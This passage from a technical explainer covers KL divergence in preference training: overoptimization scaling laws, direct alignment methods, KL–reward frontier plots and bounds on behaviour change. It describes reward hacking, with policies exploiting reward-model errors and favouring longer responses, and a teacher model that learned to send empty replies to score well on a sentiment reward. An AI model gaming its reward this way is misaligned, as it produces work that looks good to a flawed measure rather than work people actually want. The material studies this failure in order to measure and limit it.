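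The formulas describe averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave very differently. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, one prompt was the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best-of-10 answer was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. The best-of-100 answer was about a tornado and scored −0.34, but the best-of-30,000 answer, about a pothole, brought the score back up to 0.55. The pothole answer scored higher than the correct one, so even the gold score is an imperfect measure of quality.

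### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models move the peak to a higher KL and a higher gold reward. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that one value of α worked for every reward-model size, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. A larger reward model would therefore bring the kind of change shown in the example, where lowering β from 0.30 to 0.25 raises the peak gain from 1.34 to 1.85. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. The trends were roughly linear in the logarithm of the parameter count, so one can fit them to small reward models and estimate the peak for a larger one before training it.

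**Amount of data.** More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but the coefficients did not follow a clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave no more gold reward than one pass, but one pass over 8,000 gave substantially more, so the gain came from new comparisons rather than extra training steps. Larger reward models did not need many fewer comparisons than small ones to pass the 2,000 threshold, though Gao and colleagues had seen contrary results in other internal work and suspected that their setup was responsible.

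They also tested whether a reward model's loss on held-out comparisons is enough to predict how well it withstands optimization, whatever its size and training data, and found weak evidence that it is. If this holds up, a developer could use the held-out loss to judge whether a new reward model's peak is likely to be at a higher KL than the old one's, without training any policies.

**Policy size.** Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same 12-million-parameter reward model, reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same KL. The researchers had expected the larger policy to exploit the reward model sooner. They saw similar results with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. If the pattern is general, one could find the peak KL with a small policy, which takes less compute to train repeatedly, and use it for a large one. Two policy sizes are weak evidence for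 this, and the small policy's runs would not predict the size of the large policy's gain, because the larger policy started better and gained less.

### Repeated rounds with new comparisons

A developer who reaches the peak can collect new comparisons on the improved policy's responses, train a new reward model, and continue. Bai and colleagues did this roughly weekly. To separate the effect of fresh data from the effect of more data, they trained two policies with about 44,000 comparisons each. The first used only comparisons from their original models, while the second used an even split between the original models, models improved by rejection sampling, and models from earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

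Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose that training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. Each round covers d/k and gains (d/k)·(α − β·log(d/k)). Adding the k rounds gives

R(d) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k).

Training in k rounds gains β·d·log k more than a single round of the same total length. With the made-up coefficients and a d of 4.48, four rounds would gain 3.21 instead of 1.34. The peak also moves to k times its old value of d, because each round can go as far as the single-round peak.

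This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and that the distances of the rounds add up. Gao and colleagues stated both assumptions but did not test them. The second assumption fails in the earlier example of the model that adds disclaimers. Results from Bai and colleagues are evidence against the first. Their final reward model predicted people's choices 74% of the time on responses from the original models, but only 67% of the time on responses from the models trained in earlier rounds. Better responses seem harder to tell apart, so later rounds would probably gain less than earlier ones.

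Because its slope is infinite at zero, the formula also wrongly predicts that splitting the same distance into more and more rounds raises the reward without limit. Gao and colleagues note that it can only hold up to some maximum number of rounds, k. If gold scores are Gaussian with a variance of 1, the upper limit of σ·√(2K) caps the slope at 1.41. With the made-up coefficients, the formula exceeds this cap when a round's d is below 0.11. At a total d of 4.48, that happens with more than 41 rounds, so the formula is certainly wrong there, and it may fail with far fewer rounds.

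### Direct alignment methods

Quality also peaks when there is no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with a squared error and a hinge loss, respectively. They tried seven values of β for each method and model size. To measure quality, they recorded how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased.

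The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic function of KL. A quadratic function of d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well as that formula, and Gao and colleagues use this form for best-of-n. The win rates therefore support using d as the horizontal axis, but they don't show which of the two formulas is right. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, so it has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which could hide a modest difference between the two curves.

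The choice of formula matters most when extrapolating beyond the data. Quality falls back to its starting level at 4 times the peak KL under one formula and at 7.4 times under the other. If quality is measured by win rate, the formulas need an added constant, because a win rate doesn't start at zero as gold reward does. They also can't hold at extreme KLs, because a win rate must stay between 0 and 100%.

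With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KLs than the larger models and started to get worse almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size barely changes the KL at which true quality peaks. A possible explanation is that in direct alignment the policy is also the reward model, since its log ratio to π₀, multiplied by β, is the implied reward. Making the policy larger would then act like making the reward model larger.

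Rafailov and colleagues argue that quality declines even without a proxy reward because the preference data leave too much undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data compare the first two twice, with each winning once. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats the first two alike. A policy that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does one that almost always gives the third, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible responses, so training can move probability to responses that no comparison covers.

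Training logs don't help much in finding the peak for these methods, because within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Many of the loosely constrained runs did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. A developer who saves only the final model may therefore miss the peak. Saving several checkpoints during the first pass and judging samples from each is more work, but it shows where the decline begins.

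### How the KL budget grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more data helps, but had no formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theoretical setting, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and for any other response the data contain no information about quality. The best a policy can do is choose the best compared response that suits the prompt. If a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, about 2pM of the compared ones do. The highest of m Gaussian draws is on average at most σ·√(2·log m) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives

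gain ≤ σ·√( 2·log(1 + 2pM) ).

Together with the limit from KL, this caps the gain at σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more KL does not raise the cap and risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting the KL budget in proportion to log(pM).

For example, with M = 300,000 comparisons and one response in 1,000 suiting a given prompt (p = 0.001), log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 nats. Doubling the comparisons raises it to 7.1. Best-of-n has a KL close to log n − 1, so n should grow roughly in proportion to M. The fraction p is hard to measure. Aouad and colleagues treat it as a stylized way to express how well comparisons on some prompts generalize to others.

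They tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge. A language model of 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, adding whole prompts to increase the number. They then optimized against each proxy on 128 new prompts, either with best-of-n for n up to 8,192 or with the exponential reweighting described earlier, and recorded the highest average gold reward. For each proxy size and type of label, they fitted a straight line to the peak gain against several functions of M. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each line explains:

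| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The noisy labels came from random draws in which the response with the higher gold score was more likely, but not certain, to win. About a third of these labels differed from the exact ones.

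The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they separate √(log M) from log M much less well. With exact labels, statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies but found no difference for the smallest. With noisy labels, log M fitted slightly but not significantly better for the smallest proxy. The two functions are hard to tell apart because, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, √(log M) departs from a straight-line function of log M by at most 4% of its total rise.

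The experiment measured the gold reward at the peak, while the advice about the KL budget concerns K, the KL at which the peak occurs. If policies at their peaks turn KL into gold reward with about the same efficiency, the gain is proportional to √K. A gain that grows as √(log M) then implies that K grows as log M. The fitted lines include a constant, which makes this inference less exact.

Aouad and colleagues did not train any policies or use any human labels, and they name both as future work. Reinforcement learning uses more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a budget in nats from their experiment would be too small for PPO. The rule that the budget is proportional to log M is more useful for adjusting a budget that a developer has already found by experiment. If true quality peaked at 20 nats in PPO runs with M = 10,000 comparisons, the rule would give a budget of 25 nats for 100,000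 comparisons. New runs could start by checking policies on either side of that value.

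## Comparing training runs on a KL–reward plot

Two training runs rarely end at the same KL, so comparing their final rewards tends to favour the one that moved further from the initial policy. Researchers avoid this bias by plotting reward against KL for many models from each method. The highest reward that a method reaches at each KL is its KL–reward frontier. A method with a higher frontier gets more reward at the same KL.

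### Tracing the frontier

1. Fix everything the methods can share: π₀, the training prompts, the reward model and the maximum response length.
2. Sweep the dose for each method over a similar range of KL, using whichever setting controls it (a penalty coefficient, a target KL, n or the number of steps). Give every method about the same number of runs, and repeat each sweep with several random seeds.
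3. Let every finished model answer the same held-out prompts, and compute its KL and its reward from the same responses.
4. Plot every run, including those that collapsed, and put π₀ itself at a KL of zero.
5. Trace the upper envelope of each method's points, one envelope per seed.
6. Pick several KL values that all the sweeps cover, read each method's reward from its envelopes, and report the differences with their spread across seeds.

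The simplest envelope is a staircase showing, at each KL, the highest reward of any run at or below that KL. Straight lines between runs can also be used where they lie above the staircase. Suppose one policy earns a reward of 1 at 4 nats and another earns 2 at 16 nats. If a fair coin toss before each response decides which policy answers, the average reward is 1.5. KL is convex, so the mixture's KL is at most the average of the two, or 10 nats. Changing the coin's odds reaches the other points on the line.

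An envelope favors the method with more runs, because the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. If each measured reward has a random error of 0.1 points, the best of 4 equally good runs will look 0.10 points better than it is, on average, and the best of 20 will look 0.19 points better. Scoring the winning runs again on fresh prompts removes the part of this error that comes from the sample of prompts and responses. Averaging over seeds reduces the rest.

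### A worked comparison

Here are two invented runs, with each gain measured from the initial policy's reward:

| KL in nats | Run A's gain | Run B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 2.0 | 2.8 (end of run) |
| 25 | 2.5 | |
| 36 | 3.0 (end of run) | |

Run A finishes with a higher reward than run B, 3.0 against 2.8, but B has the higher reward at every KL that both runs reached. A reached the reward that B had at 16 nats only at about 31 nats.

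The table does not show how B would perform beyond 16 nats. If its trend continued, B would gain 4.2 points at 36 nats, but it might collapse before then, and only a longer run could show whether it does. A developer who can accept 36 nats and has no time to train B further should still choose A, if the reward is trustworthy.

Dividing each run's final gain by its KL is an unreliable way to compare runs. When reward rises with the square root of KL, this ratio falls as a run goes on, so it favors runs that stop early. It happens to rank A and B correctly, at 0.08 and 0.18 points per nat, but the ratio at A's first checkpoint is 0.5, six times its final value. Dividing by d instead gives 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B, but this works only because the invented curves follow the square-root rule exactly.

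The same rule applies when interpolating between measured rewards. If the experimenter had measured B only at 1 and 16 nats, linear interpolation in KL would give a gain of 1.12 at 4 nats, whereas interpolation in d would give the correct 1.4.

### From the DPO paper to later algorithms

Ziegler and colleagues plotted reward against KL in 2019 to study a single method, and *Direct Preference Optimization* later used the same kind of plot to compare methods. It trained a version of GPT-2 to continue the openings of film reviews with positive sentiment. An existing sentiment classifier labelled the training pairs and also scored the outputs for the plot, so the plotted reward was true quality by construction. In the 22 runs described earlier, DPO had the highest reward across the range of KL, exceeding even a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's score.

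DPO and PPO with a KL penalty have the same optimal policy, the tilted initial policy, so the gap between them reflects how closely each algorithm approached it. The gap therefore depends on tuning, and a strong method with poor settings can look the same on a frontier plot as a weak method. The result also comes from only one short-text task on a small model.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the plot to evaluate a change to PPO called Attention Based Credit (ABC). PPO normally has to learn which tokens contributed to a response's score. ABC spreads the score over the tokens in proportion to the reward model's attention to each. The paper proves that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so any advantage has to come from easier optimization.

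The plot comparing ABC with ordinary PPO traces mean reward against mean KL over the course of training, with the same KL target for both methods and no sweep over training strength. ABC earned more reward at almost every KL. PPO's path had a hook at the end because its KL rose too far and then fell. Such a path shows a run's KL and reward at each point in training, but a policy that is still improving may not have reached the best reward available at its current KL. Two methods could therefore have the same frontier of best reward at each KL and still trace different paths because one learns faster.

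Another comparison with PPO is closer to the full procedure. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, trained a model to estimate the value of each possible next token, meaning the reward it can expect after choosing that token, less the KL penalty still to come. In their method, KLQ, the value of a token is

τ · [ log π(token) − log π₀(token) ] + V,

where τ is the penalty coefficient and V is the value of the text so far. Adjusting the values therefore adjusts the policy automatically. They varied τ for KLQ and for PPO on summarization and on dialogue, using models with about 1 billion parameters. The vertical axis showed the reward model's score on held-out prompts at the end of training.

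The two frontiers were very similar. The curves went down as well as up, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign of heavy noise between runs. They lacked the computing power for many repeats. They then asked GPT-4o mini to choose between the two methods' responses, and it preferred KLQ at every value of τ on both tasks. This may reflect better generalization, as they suggest, but the runs were matched on τ, not on KL, so part of the preference could come from a difference in KL. The test also used only 32 prompts per task.

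In February 2026, He and colleagues introduced DAR, a method built on their double penalty. DAR trains the model on its own responses, giving more weight to those with high rewards and less to those that have become much more likely than under π₀. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, they varied β for DAR and for standard algorithms such as GRPO on summarization, helpfulness and harmlessness. The 72-billion-parameter language model that supplied the training rewards also scored the responses from 1 to 10. He and colleagues report that DAR had the best frontier on all three tasks.

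The horizontal axis undermines this claim. For DAR, it shows the quantity that DAR's penalty restrains,

0.1 · KL(π‖π₀) + 0.9 · KL(π‖π_t),

where π_t is the current policy that generated the latest batch. Suppose a DAR model is 20 nats from π₀ and 0.5 nats from π_t. Its point goes at 2.45, while a model trained with an ordinary penalty and equally far from π₀ goes at 20. Readers can recover a limit but not the true value. Because the second term is never negative, the KL from π₀ is at most ten times the plotted number. The plot therefore can't show that DAR earns more at the same distance from π₀.

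The vertical differences are still informative. DAR's peak reward was higher than the other methods' on summarization and helpfulness, and about level on harmlessness. A separate judge, GPT-4-Turbo, preferred DAR's responses to the initial model's 92% of the time on average across the three tasks, and GRPO's 85% of the time. These results support DAR as a way of producing preferred responses, but the KL divergence it required is unknown.

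In April 2026, Sun, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Importance Sampling*, introduced Rejection-Gated Policy Optimization (RGPO). RGPO replaces PPO's clipping with a smooth function that fades out samples whose probability has changed a lot. It also penalizes KL from both the previous policy and π₀. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on helpfulness prompts with one setting per method and three seeds, then averaged the last 100 of 400 iterations. The reward came from the public reward model that they had used in training. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds:

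| Method | Reward | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.211 ± 0.046 | 0.434 ± 0.054 |
| GRPO | 0.236 ± 0.023 | 0.778 ± 0.153 |
| RGPO | 0.243 ± 0.056 | 0.364 ± 0.019 |

GRPO drifted 2.1 times as far from π₀ as RGPO did, and 1.8 times as far as PPO. The paper's text gives 2.1 as the ratio to PPO, but the figures in its table give 1.8. Some of the drift is probably due to the training setup rather than the algorithm, because GRPO ran without its usual penalty for moving away from π₀, while the other two ran with a penalty coefficient of 0.05.

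Sun and colleagues say that RGPO achieves both higher reward and lower KL than GRPO and PPO. The KL differences are large compared with the spread between seeds, especially the difference from GRPO. The reward differences are smaller than their standard errors. RGPO leads GRPO by 0.007 points, with a standard error of about 0.035, and PPO by 0.032, with a standard error of about 0.042. RGPO therefore appears to have earned about the same reward with less KL.

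They also list DPO with a KL of 0.079, but they give no reward for it because it receives no reward signal during training. They could still have scored the finished model's responses with the reward model, as in step 3 of the procedure.

### Which reward goes on the vertical axis

The DPO paper plotted gold reward on the vertical axis, while the four later plots used the score that training was maximizing. This choice can change which run looks better, as Gao and colleagues found when they studied the KL penalty.

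In those runs, where the policy and the reward model each had 1.2 billion parameters, the penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL but affected gold reward only as early stopping would. The penalty would therefore look like an improvement on a plot of proxy reward against KL, but runs with and without it would look equally good on a plot of gold reward against KL.

At a given KL, the penalty raised proxy reward but not gold reward, so the extra proxy reward probably came from exploiting the reward model's errors. If the penalty had only reduced KL from changes that don't affect reward, gold reward should have risen too. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, Gao and colleagues left it out of their other experiments.

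The experiment shows that one method can have a higher proxy frontier than another but the same gold frontier. A plot that uses the same reward model for training and scoring is therefore stronger evidence of how well a method optimizes that reward model than of quality. The result may depend on hyperparameters, so it doesn't show that KL penalties never improve quality.

Held-out prompts test whether the policy's behaviour carries over to new prompts, but they don't correct for errors in the reward model. A reward model that overrates long answers will overrate them on new prompts too. A better optimizer might make this worse, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC could increase overfitting to the reward model. They saw no sign of it but had not explored the question fully. In their dialogue task, an automated judge preferred ABC's answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time, which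 is some reassurance, although that comparison did not plot the results against KL.

The remedy is to score the models with a judge that was not used in training. This could be a panel of people, a larger reward model trained on separate comparisons, or another company's language model. Judging every run is expensive, so an experimenter can use the proxy plot to choose which KLs to compare and judge only the runs near them. It is best to judge all of those runs, because the one with the highest proxy reward may not have the highest quality.

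The judge also needs checking. He et al. found that their 72-billion-parameter annotator agreed with human preference labels on about 74% of pairs. When methods differ by only a few percentage points, the judge's own biases could matter as much as the training.

Rewards from runs trained on different reward models may not be directly comparable, because a one-point difference can mean different things on each model's scale. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy reward model so that its score differences predicted the gold model's preferences with the right degree of confidence. Scoring all the runs with the same gold model avoids the problem.

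### Equal KL is not equal optimization

A frontier plot shows which method earns more reward at a given KL from π₀, and this comparison makes sense for any pair of methods. KL is less reliable as a measure of training strength across methods, because two policies at 10 nats may have been optimized against the reward model to very different degrees.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy π₀ than best-of-n does. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to π₀, since it only chooses among responses sampled from π₀, while each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy left by the previous step, so the changes accumulate.

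The made-up coefficients from the last section show how comparing methods at the same KL can mislead. At 12.5 nats, best-of-n would be past its peak and down to 83% of its best gain, while reinforcement learning would still be improving, at 98% of its best gain. A researcher who treated 12.5 nats as the same amount of optimization for both would conclude that best-of-n is much more prone to overoptimization, even though the two methods are at different stages of their curves.

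Gao and colleagues also plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, and the curves for reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike. Early on, reinforcement learning still needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher. So best-of-n is the better choice when KL must stay low, but reinforcement learning gave the better model when KL was not limited.

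"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" describes KL as "an inadequate metric for quantity of (over)optimization" when comparing different optimization methods. The KL–reward frontier plots from the DPO paper onwards all compare different algorithms, so they should be read as showing how much KL each algorithm needs to reach a given reward.

A plot of gold reward against proxy reward is better for checking whether two methods overoptimize to the same extent. It requires scoring all the methods with the same proxy reward model. DPO can be included, since any reward model can score its responses. However, DPO did not train against that reward model, so a small gap between its proxy and gold scores would be less surprising than for a method that did.

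### Response length

Response length can distort both axes, because longer responses accumulate more KL and many reward models favour them. A method that lengthens responses will then move its points up and to the right even if the responses are no better.

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether controlling for length would prevent overoptimization in DPO. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the summarization task with the usual loss, and again with an added term that discourages the model from preferring a response merely because it is longer. Quality still fell at high KL with both losses, so exploiting length was not the only cause. The standard loss had higher win rates at low KL, even though the length-controlled version did better once they accounted for length. Which version did better depended on the KL, so a comparison at a single KL could have favoured either one.

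He and colleagues saw a more extreme case when they reduced the weight on π₀ in DAR's penalty. The annotator's scores rose, and the responses got longer. The scores were highest with the weight at zero, but responses were then needlessly long and 8% of them lacked the marker that ends a response.

Reporting the average output length beside each point is enough to reveal most cases where length affects the comparison. If the lengths differ a lot, a second plot of KL per token shows how much of the horizontal difference comes from length. Checking that the methods had the same maximum length, which He and colleagues set at 64 tokens for summaries, also helps.

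### Other faults to look for

- **Different KLs on one axis.** DAR's blended KL is an unusual case, but simpler mix-ups are easy to make. One is to plot the KL between successive policies, which PPO code often logs next to the KL from π₀. Check that all the methods use the same reference, direction and unit.
- **Final points without curves.** One point per method, as in the RGPO plot, settles a comparison only if one method has more reward at less KL. A frontier never goes down as KL increases, so the other method's frontier must then be lower at the smaller KL. Even this assumes that the losing point was the best the losing method could do at its own KL. If the method with more reward also has more KL, two points can't show which frontier is higher.
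- **Too few seeds.** With the spread between seeds in the RGPO experiment, a reward difference of 0.032 would need about 20 seeds per method to be two standard errors from zero. The experiment had three.
- **Smoothed or fitted lines.** Brown and colleagues smoothed their curves, and He and colleagues fitted a quadratic to each method's points. Both kinds of line pass through the middle of the points, so a few badly tuned runs can drag one method's line down without changing its frontier. A quadratic can also suggest a peak in data that merely level off.
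- **Unequal tuning.** KLQ ran with default settings that other people had tuned for PPO, which may have held it back. In the DAR experiments, PPO was so sensitive to its settings that He and colleagues left it out of their second set of experiments. A frontier from a method that its users could not tune well is a lower limit on what that method can do.

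## Checking which behaviours changed at a given KL

Two models at the same KL from π₀ can have changed in different ways. One may refuse many more requests than before, while the other has only picked up a new writing style. But the KL does limit how much any single behaviour can have changed, and this limit is easy to calculate.

### The least KL a change can take

Sort every possible response to a prompt into two groups: those that show some behaviour, such as refusing, and those that don't. Call the behaviour's probability p₀ under the initial policy and p under the trained one. The KL then splits exactly into three parts:

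KL(π‖π₀) = kl(p, p₀) + p · (KL within the first group) + (1 − p) · (KL within the second group),

where kl(p, p₀) = p · log(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − p₀)].

The within-group terms compare which refusals, and which other answers, the two models write. Neither term can be negative, so the KL is never less than kl(p, p₀), the two-outcome floor. Raising a behaviour from 0.1% of responses to 50% takes at least

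0.5 · log(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.999) = 3.11 − 0.35 = 2.76 nats.

Raising a behaviour's probability from 0.1% to 50% takes a KL divergence of at least 2.76 nats from the initial policy. Raising it from 50% to 99% takes at least 0.64 nats, although the rise in percentage points is nearly the same. The first change requires more KL because it makes the behaviour 500 times as likely, while the second only about doubles its probability.

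The floor also holds for averages. The mean KL over a set of prompts is at least the floor for the mean rates on those prompts. Worked backwards, it gives the highest rate that a behaviour can reach at a given KL:

| Rate under the initial policy | Highest rate at 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 26% | 69% | 100% |

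At a KL of 0.1 nats, an initially one-in-a-thousand behaviour can't have become common across the prompts measured, but at 10 nats almost any change is possible. Pinsker's inequality is simpler but looser, limiting the change in any behaviour's probability to √(KL/2). That is 22 percentage points at 0.1 nats, and from 2 nats upwards it allows any change at all.

The floor is also a check on the KL measurement. If a behaviour rises from 0.1% to 50% on some prompts, the floor is 2.76 nats, so a logged KL of 0.69 nats on the same prompts is too low. The code may have computed KL(π₀‖π) instead, whose floor for this change is 0.69. Labelling mistakes weaken the check but don't invalidate it. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of normal responses would measure rates of 1.1% and 50.5%, which would lower the floor to 1.59 nats.

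### How far a prompt can shift a recommendation

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, used the floor to study businesses that ask commercial models for advice. These businesses can rewrite the prompt but can't retrain the model. Park assumed that in any situation the model's answers can move only a limited KL from its answers under neutral wording. This KL is measured from the finished model under a neutral prompt, not from the policy before preference training.

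A model that recommends option B 90% of the time needs a KL divergence of at least 0.51 nats to reach an even split. The minimum is 1.61 nats at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%. Park tested the idea on 20 business decisions. In one, a food company with legal but rising contamination readings can either keep producing and monitor them (A) or halt production (B). Each model answered 50 times under neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three framings that favoured A, which were pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition. A reversal means B fell below half of the answers.

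| Model | Decisions where B led under neutral wording | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

For the instruct version of Llama, reversals became rarer as the floor rose. Of the 4 decisions with a floor below 0.3 nats, 2 were reversed by at least one framing, as were 2 of the 6 with a floor between 0.3 and 1 nat. No framing reversed the two decisions with a floor above 1 nat, or the seven in which all 50 neutral answers were B.

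These are small numbers, and the floor doesn't explain why GPT-5 mini reversed 15 times as often as Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models chose B in all 50 neutral answers, which shows only that the true rate is probably above 93%, so the floor for each is probably 0.66 nats or more. The KL limit on prompting is also a modelling assumption, since no theorem rules out a new prompt moving a model by many nats.

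The floor applies more directly to the two Llama models. Averaged over the 20 decisions, the base model chose B 49% of the time and the instruct model 89%, so post-training must have moved the model by at least about 0.36 nats on these prompts.

### Changes that add KL without altering behaviour

The within-group terms can be much larger than the floor. Suppose a model refuses 20% of borderline requests both before and after training. If training makes every refusal use a wording that appeared in only 1 in 100 of the initial model's refusals, the KL rises by 0.2 · log 100, or 0.92 nats. Tripling the refusal rate to 60% without changing the wording adds only 0.38 nats, so judging by KL alone would make the rewording seem the bigger change. This illustrates the earlier point from Gao and colleagues that KL can be a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed.

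An experimenter who labels responses for a behaviour can calculate how much of the KL comes from a change in how often that behaviour occurs. If the run with 60% refusals ended at 10 nats, refusing more often explains 0.38 nats, and the other 9.6 come from changes within the refusals and within the non-refusals. Dividing the responses into finer categories, for example by length or format, can increase the explained part but not reduce it.

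The calculation needs p₀, which is hard to measure when the initial model almost never shows the behaviour. The trained model's own samples can supply it:

p₀ = average over responses y from π of [π₀(y|x)/π(y|x) if y shows the behaviour, otherwise 0].

The log probabilities saved for the KL estimate are enough to estimate, from the trained model's samples, how often the initial model shows a behaviour. This estimate tends to be too low, because the initial model may show the behaviour in ways that the trained model rarely writes. The minimum KL needed to explain an increase in the behaviour then comes out too high.

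### Averages over prompts

A mean KL can also hide a large change on a few prompts. If training moves the model by 50 nats on one prompt in a thousand and leaves the rest alone, the mean is only 0.05 nats, but the model may do something on that one prompt that it never did before. If training instead moved the model by 0.05 nats on every prompt, the mean would be the same, but the probability of any given behaviour could not change by more than 16 percentage points on any prompt.

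The floor for average rates doesn't reveal a change confined to a few prompts, because a behaviour that appears every time on one prompt in a thousand has an average rate of only 0.1%. A random sample of 512 prompts, the number Amini and colleagues used, also has a 60% chance of including none of the affected prompts. Choosing prompts by category (medical questions, requests about the model itself, borderline requests) and reporting a KL for each category makes such a change much easier to find.

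### A budget for a whole conversation

In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, reinforcement learning produced a large change in behaviour with little KL. They used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a model with no preference training, as both π₀ and a simulated student. The policy in training played the teacher. A small classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

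A constant KL penalty per token did not work. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The researchers instead designed the policy network so that its KL from Mixtral over a whole conversation could not exceed a set budget, which they gradually raised to 10 or 20 nats during training.

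The teachers learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and shorter turns leave room for more turns. The 20-nat teacher used much of its KL budget on the first few empty replies. Later ones added little KL, because Mixtral already gives a high probability to more empty replies once a conversation consists of them. This teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. The 10-nat teacher used almost its whole budget on the same strategy but only partly succeeded.

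GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. It rated the base model more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat teacher in 96% of comparisons, and more so than the 10-nat teacher in 71%.

Cohen and colleagues then lengthened the conversations while keeping the total KL budget the same, which lowered the KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although one might expect a lower KL per token to keep each part of the conversation closer to the base model.

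Some invented numbers show why. Say the base model gives an empty reply a probability of 1% on the first turn, 20% after one empty reply, 60% after two and 90% from then on. A teacher that is always silent has this KL:

| Turns | Total KL | KL per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 0.32 |

The behaviour is the same in every row, but the KL per turn falls by a factor of seven. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of total KL. Per-token KL is still reasonable for describing a change spread evenly through the text, such as a shift in vocabulary.

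They also argue that the teacher had moved further from human behaviour than from Mixtral. Since e^10 is about 22,000, a policy that always stays silent can be within 10 nats of human teachers only if at least one human conversation in 22,000 is silent in the same way, which they find implausible. This is the two-outcome floor with p = 1. The argument is weaker for a teacher that is silent only some of the time. If it were silent in half its conversations, the floor would exceed 10 nats only if humans were silent in fewer than about one conversation in two billion.

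The evidence comes from a single task, with three runs at each budget. The researchers ran a fourth 10-nat teacher but discarded it because it earned much less reward. Discarding it biases the sample towards strong effects.

### The theorem about imitators

The experiment accompanies a theorem about an idealized base policy that learns to imitate trusted people by Bayesian inference over all computable models of their behaviour. Each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's prior weight. The agent acts in one long episode without resets, and at some point an event occurs that has never happened before.

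Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any target reward below the maximum, there is then a policy that achieves it and whose KL from the imitator depends on neither the amount of training data nor how the trusted people behave. In bits, this KL is at most a constant plus the lengths of three programs: one that computes the reward, one that recognizes the event, and one that computes a number that depends on the target reward and the history.

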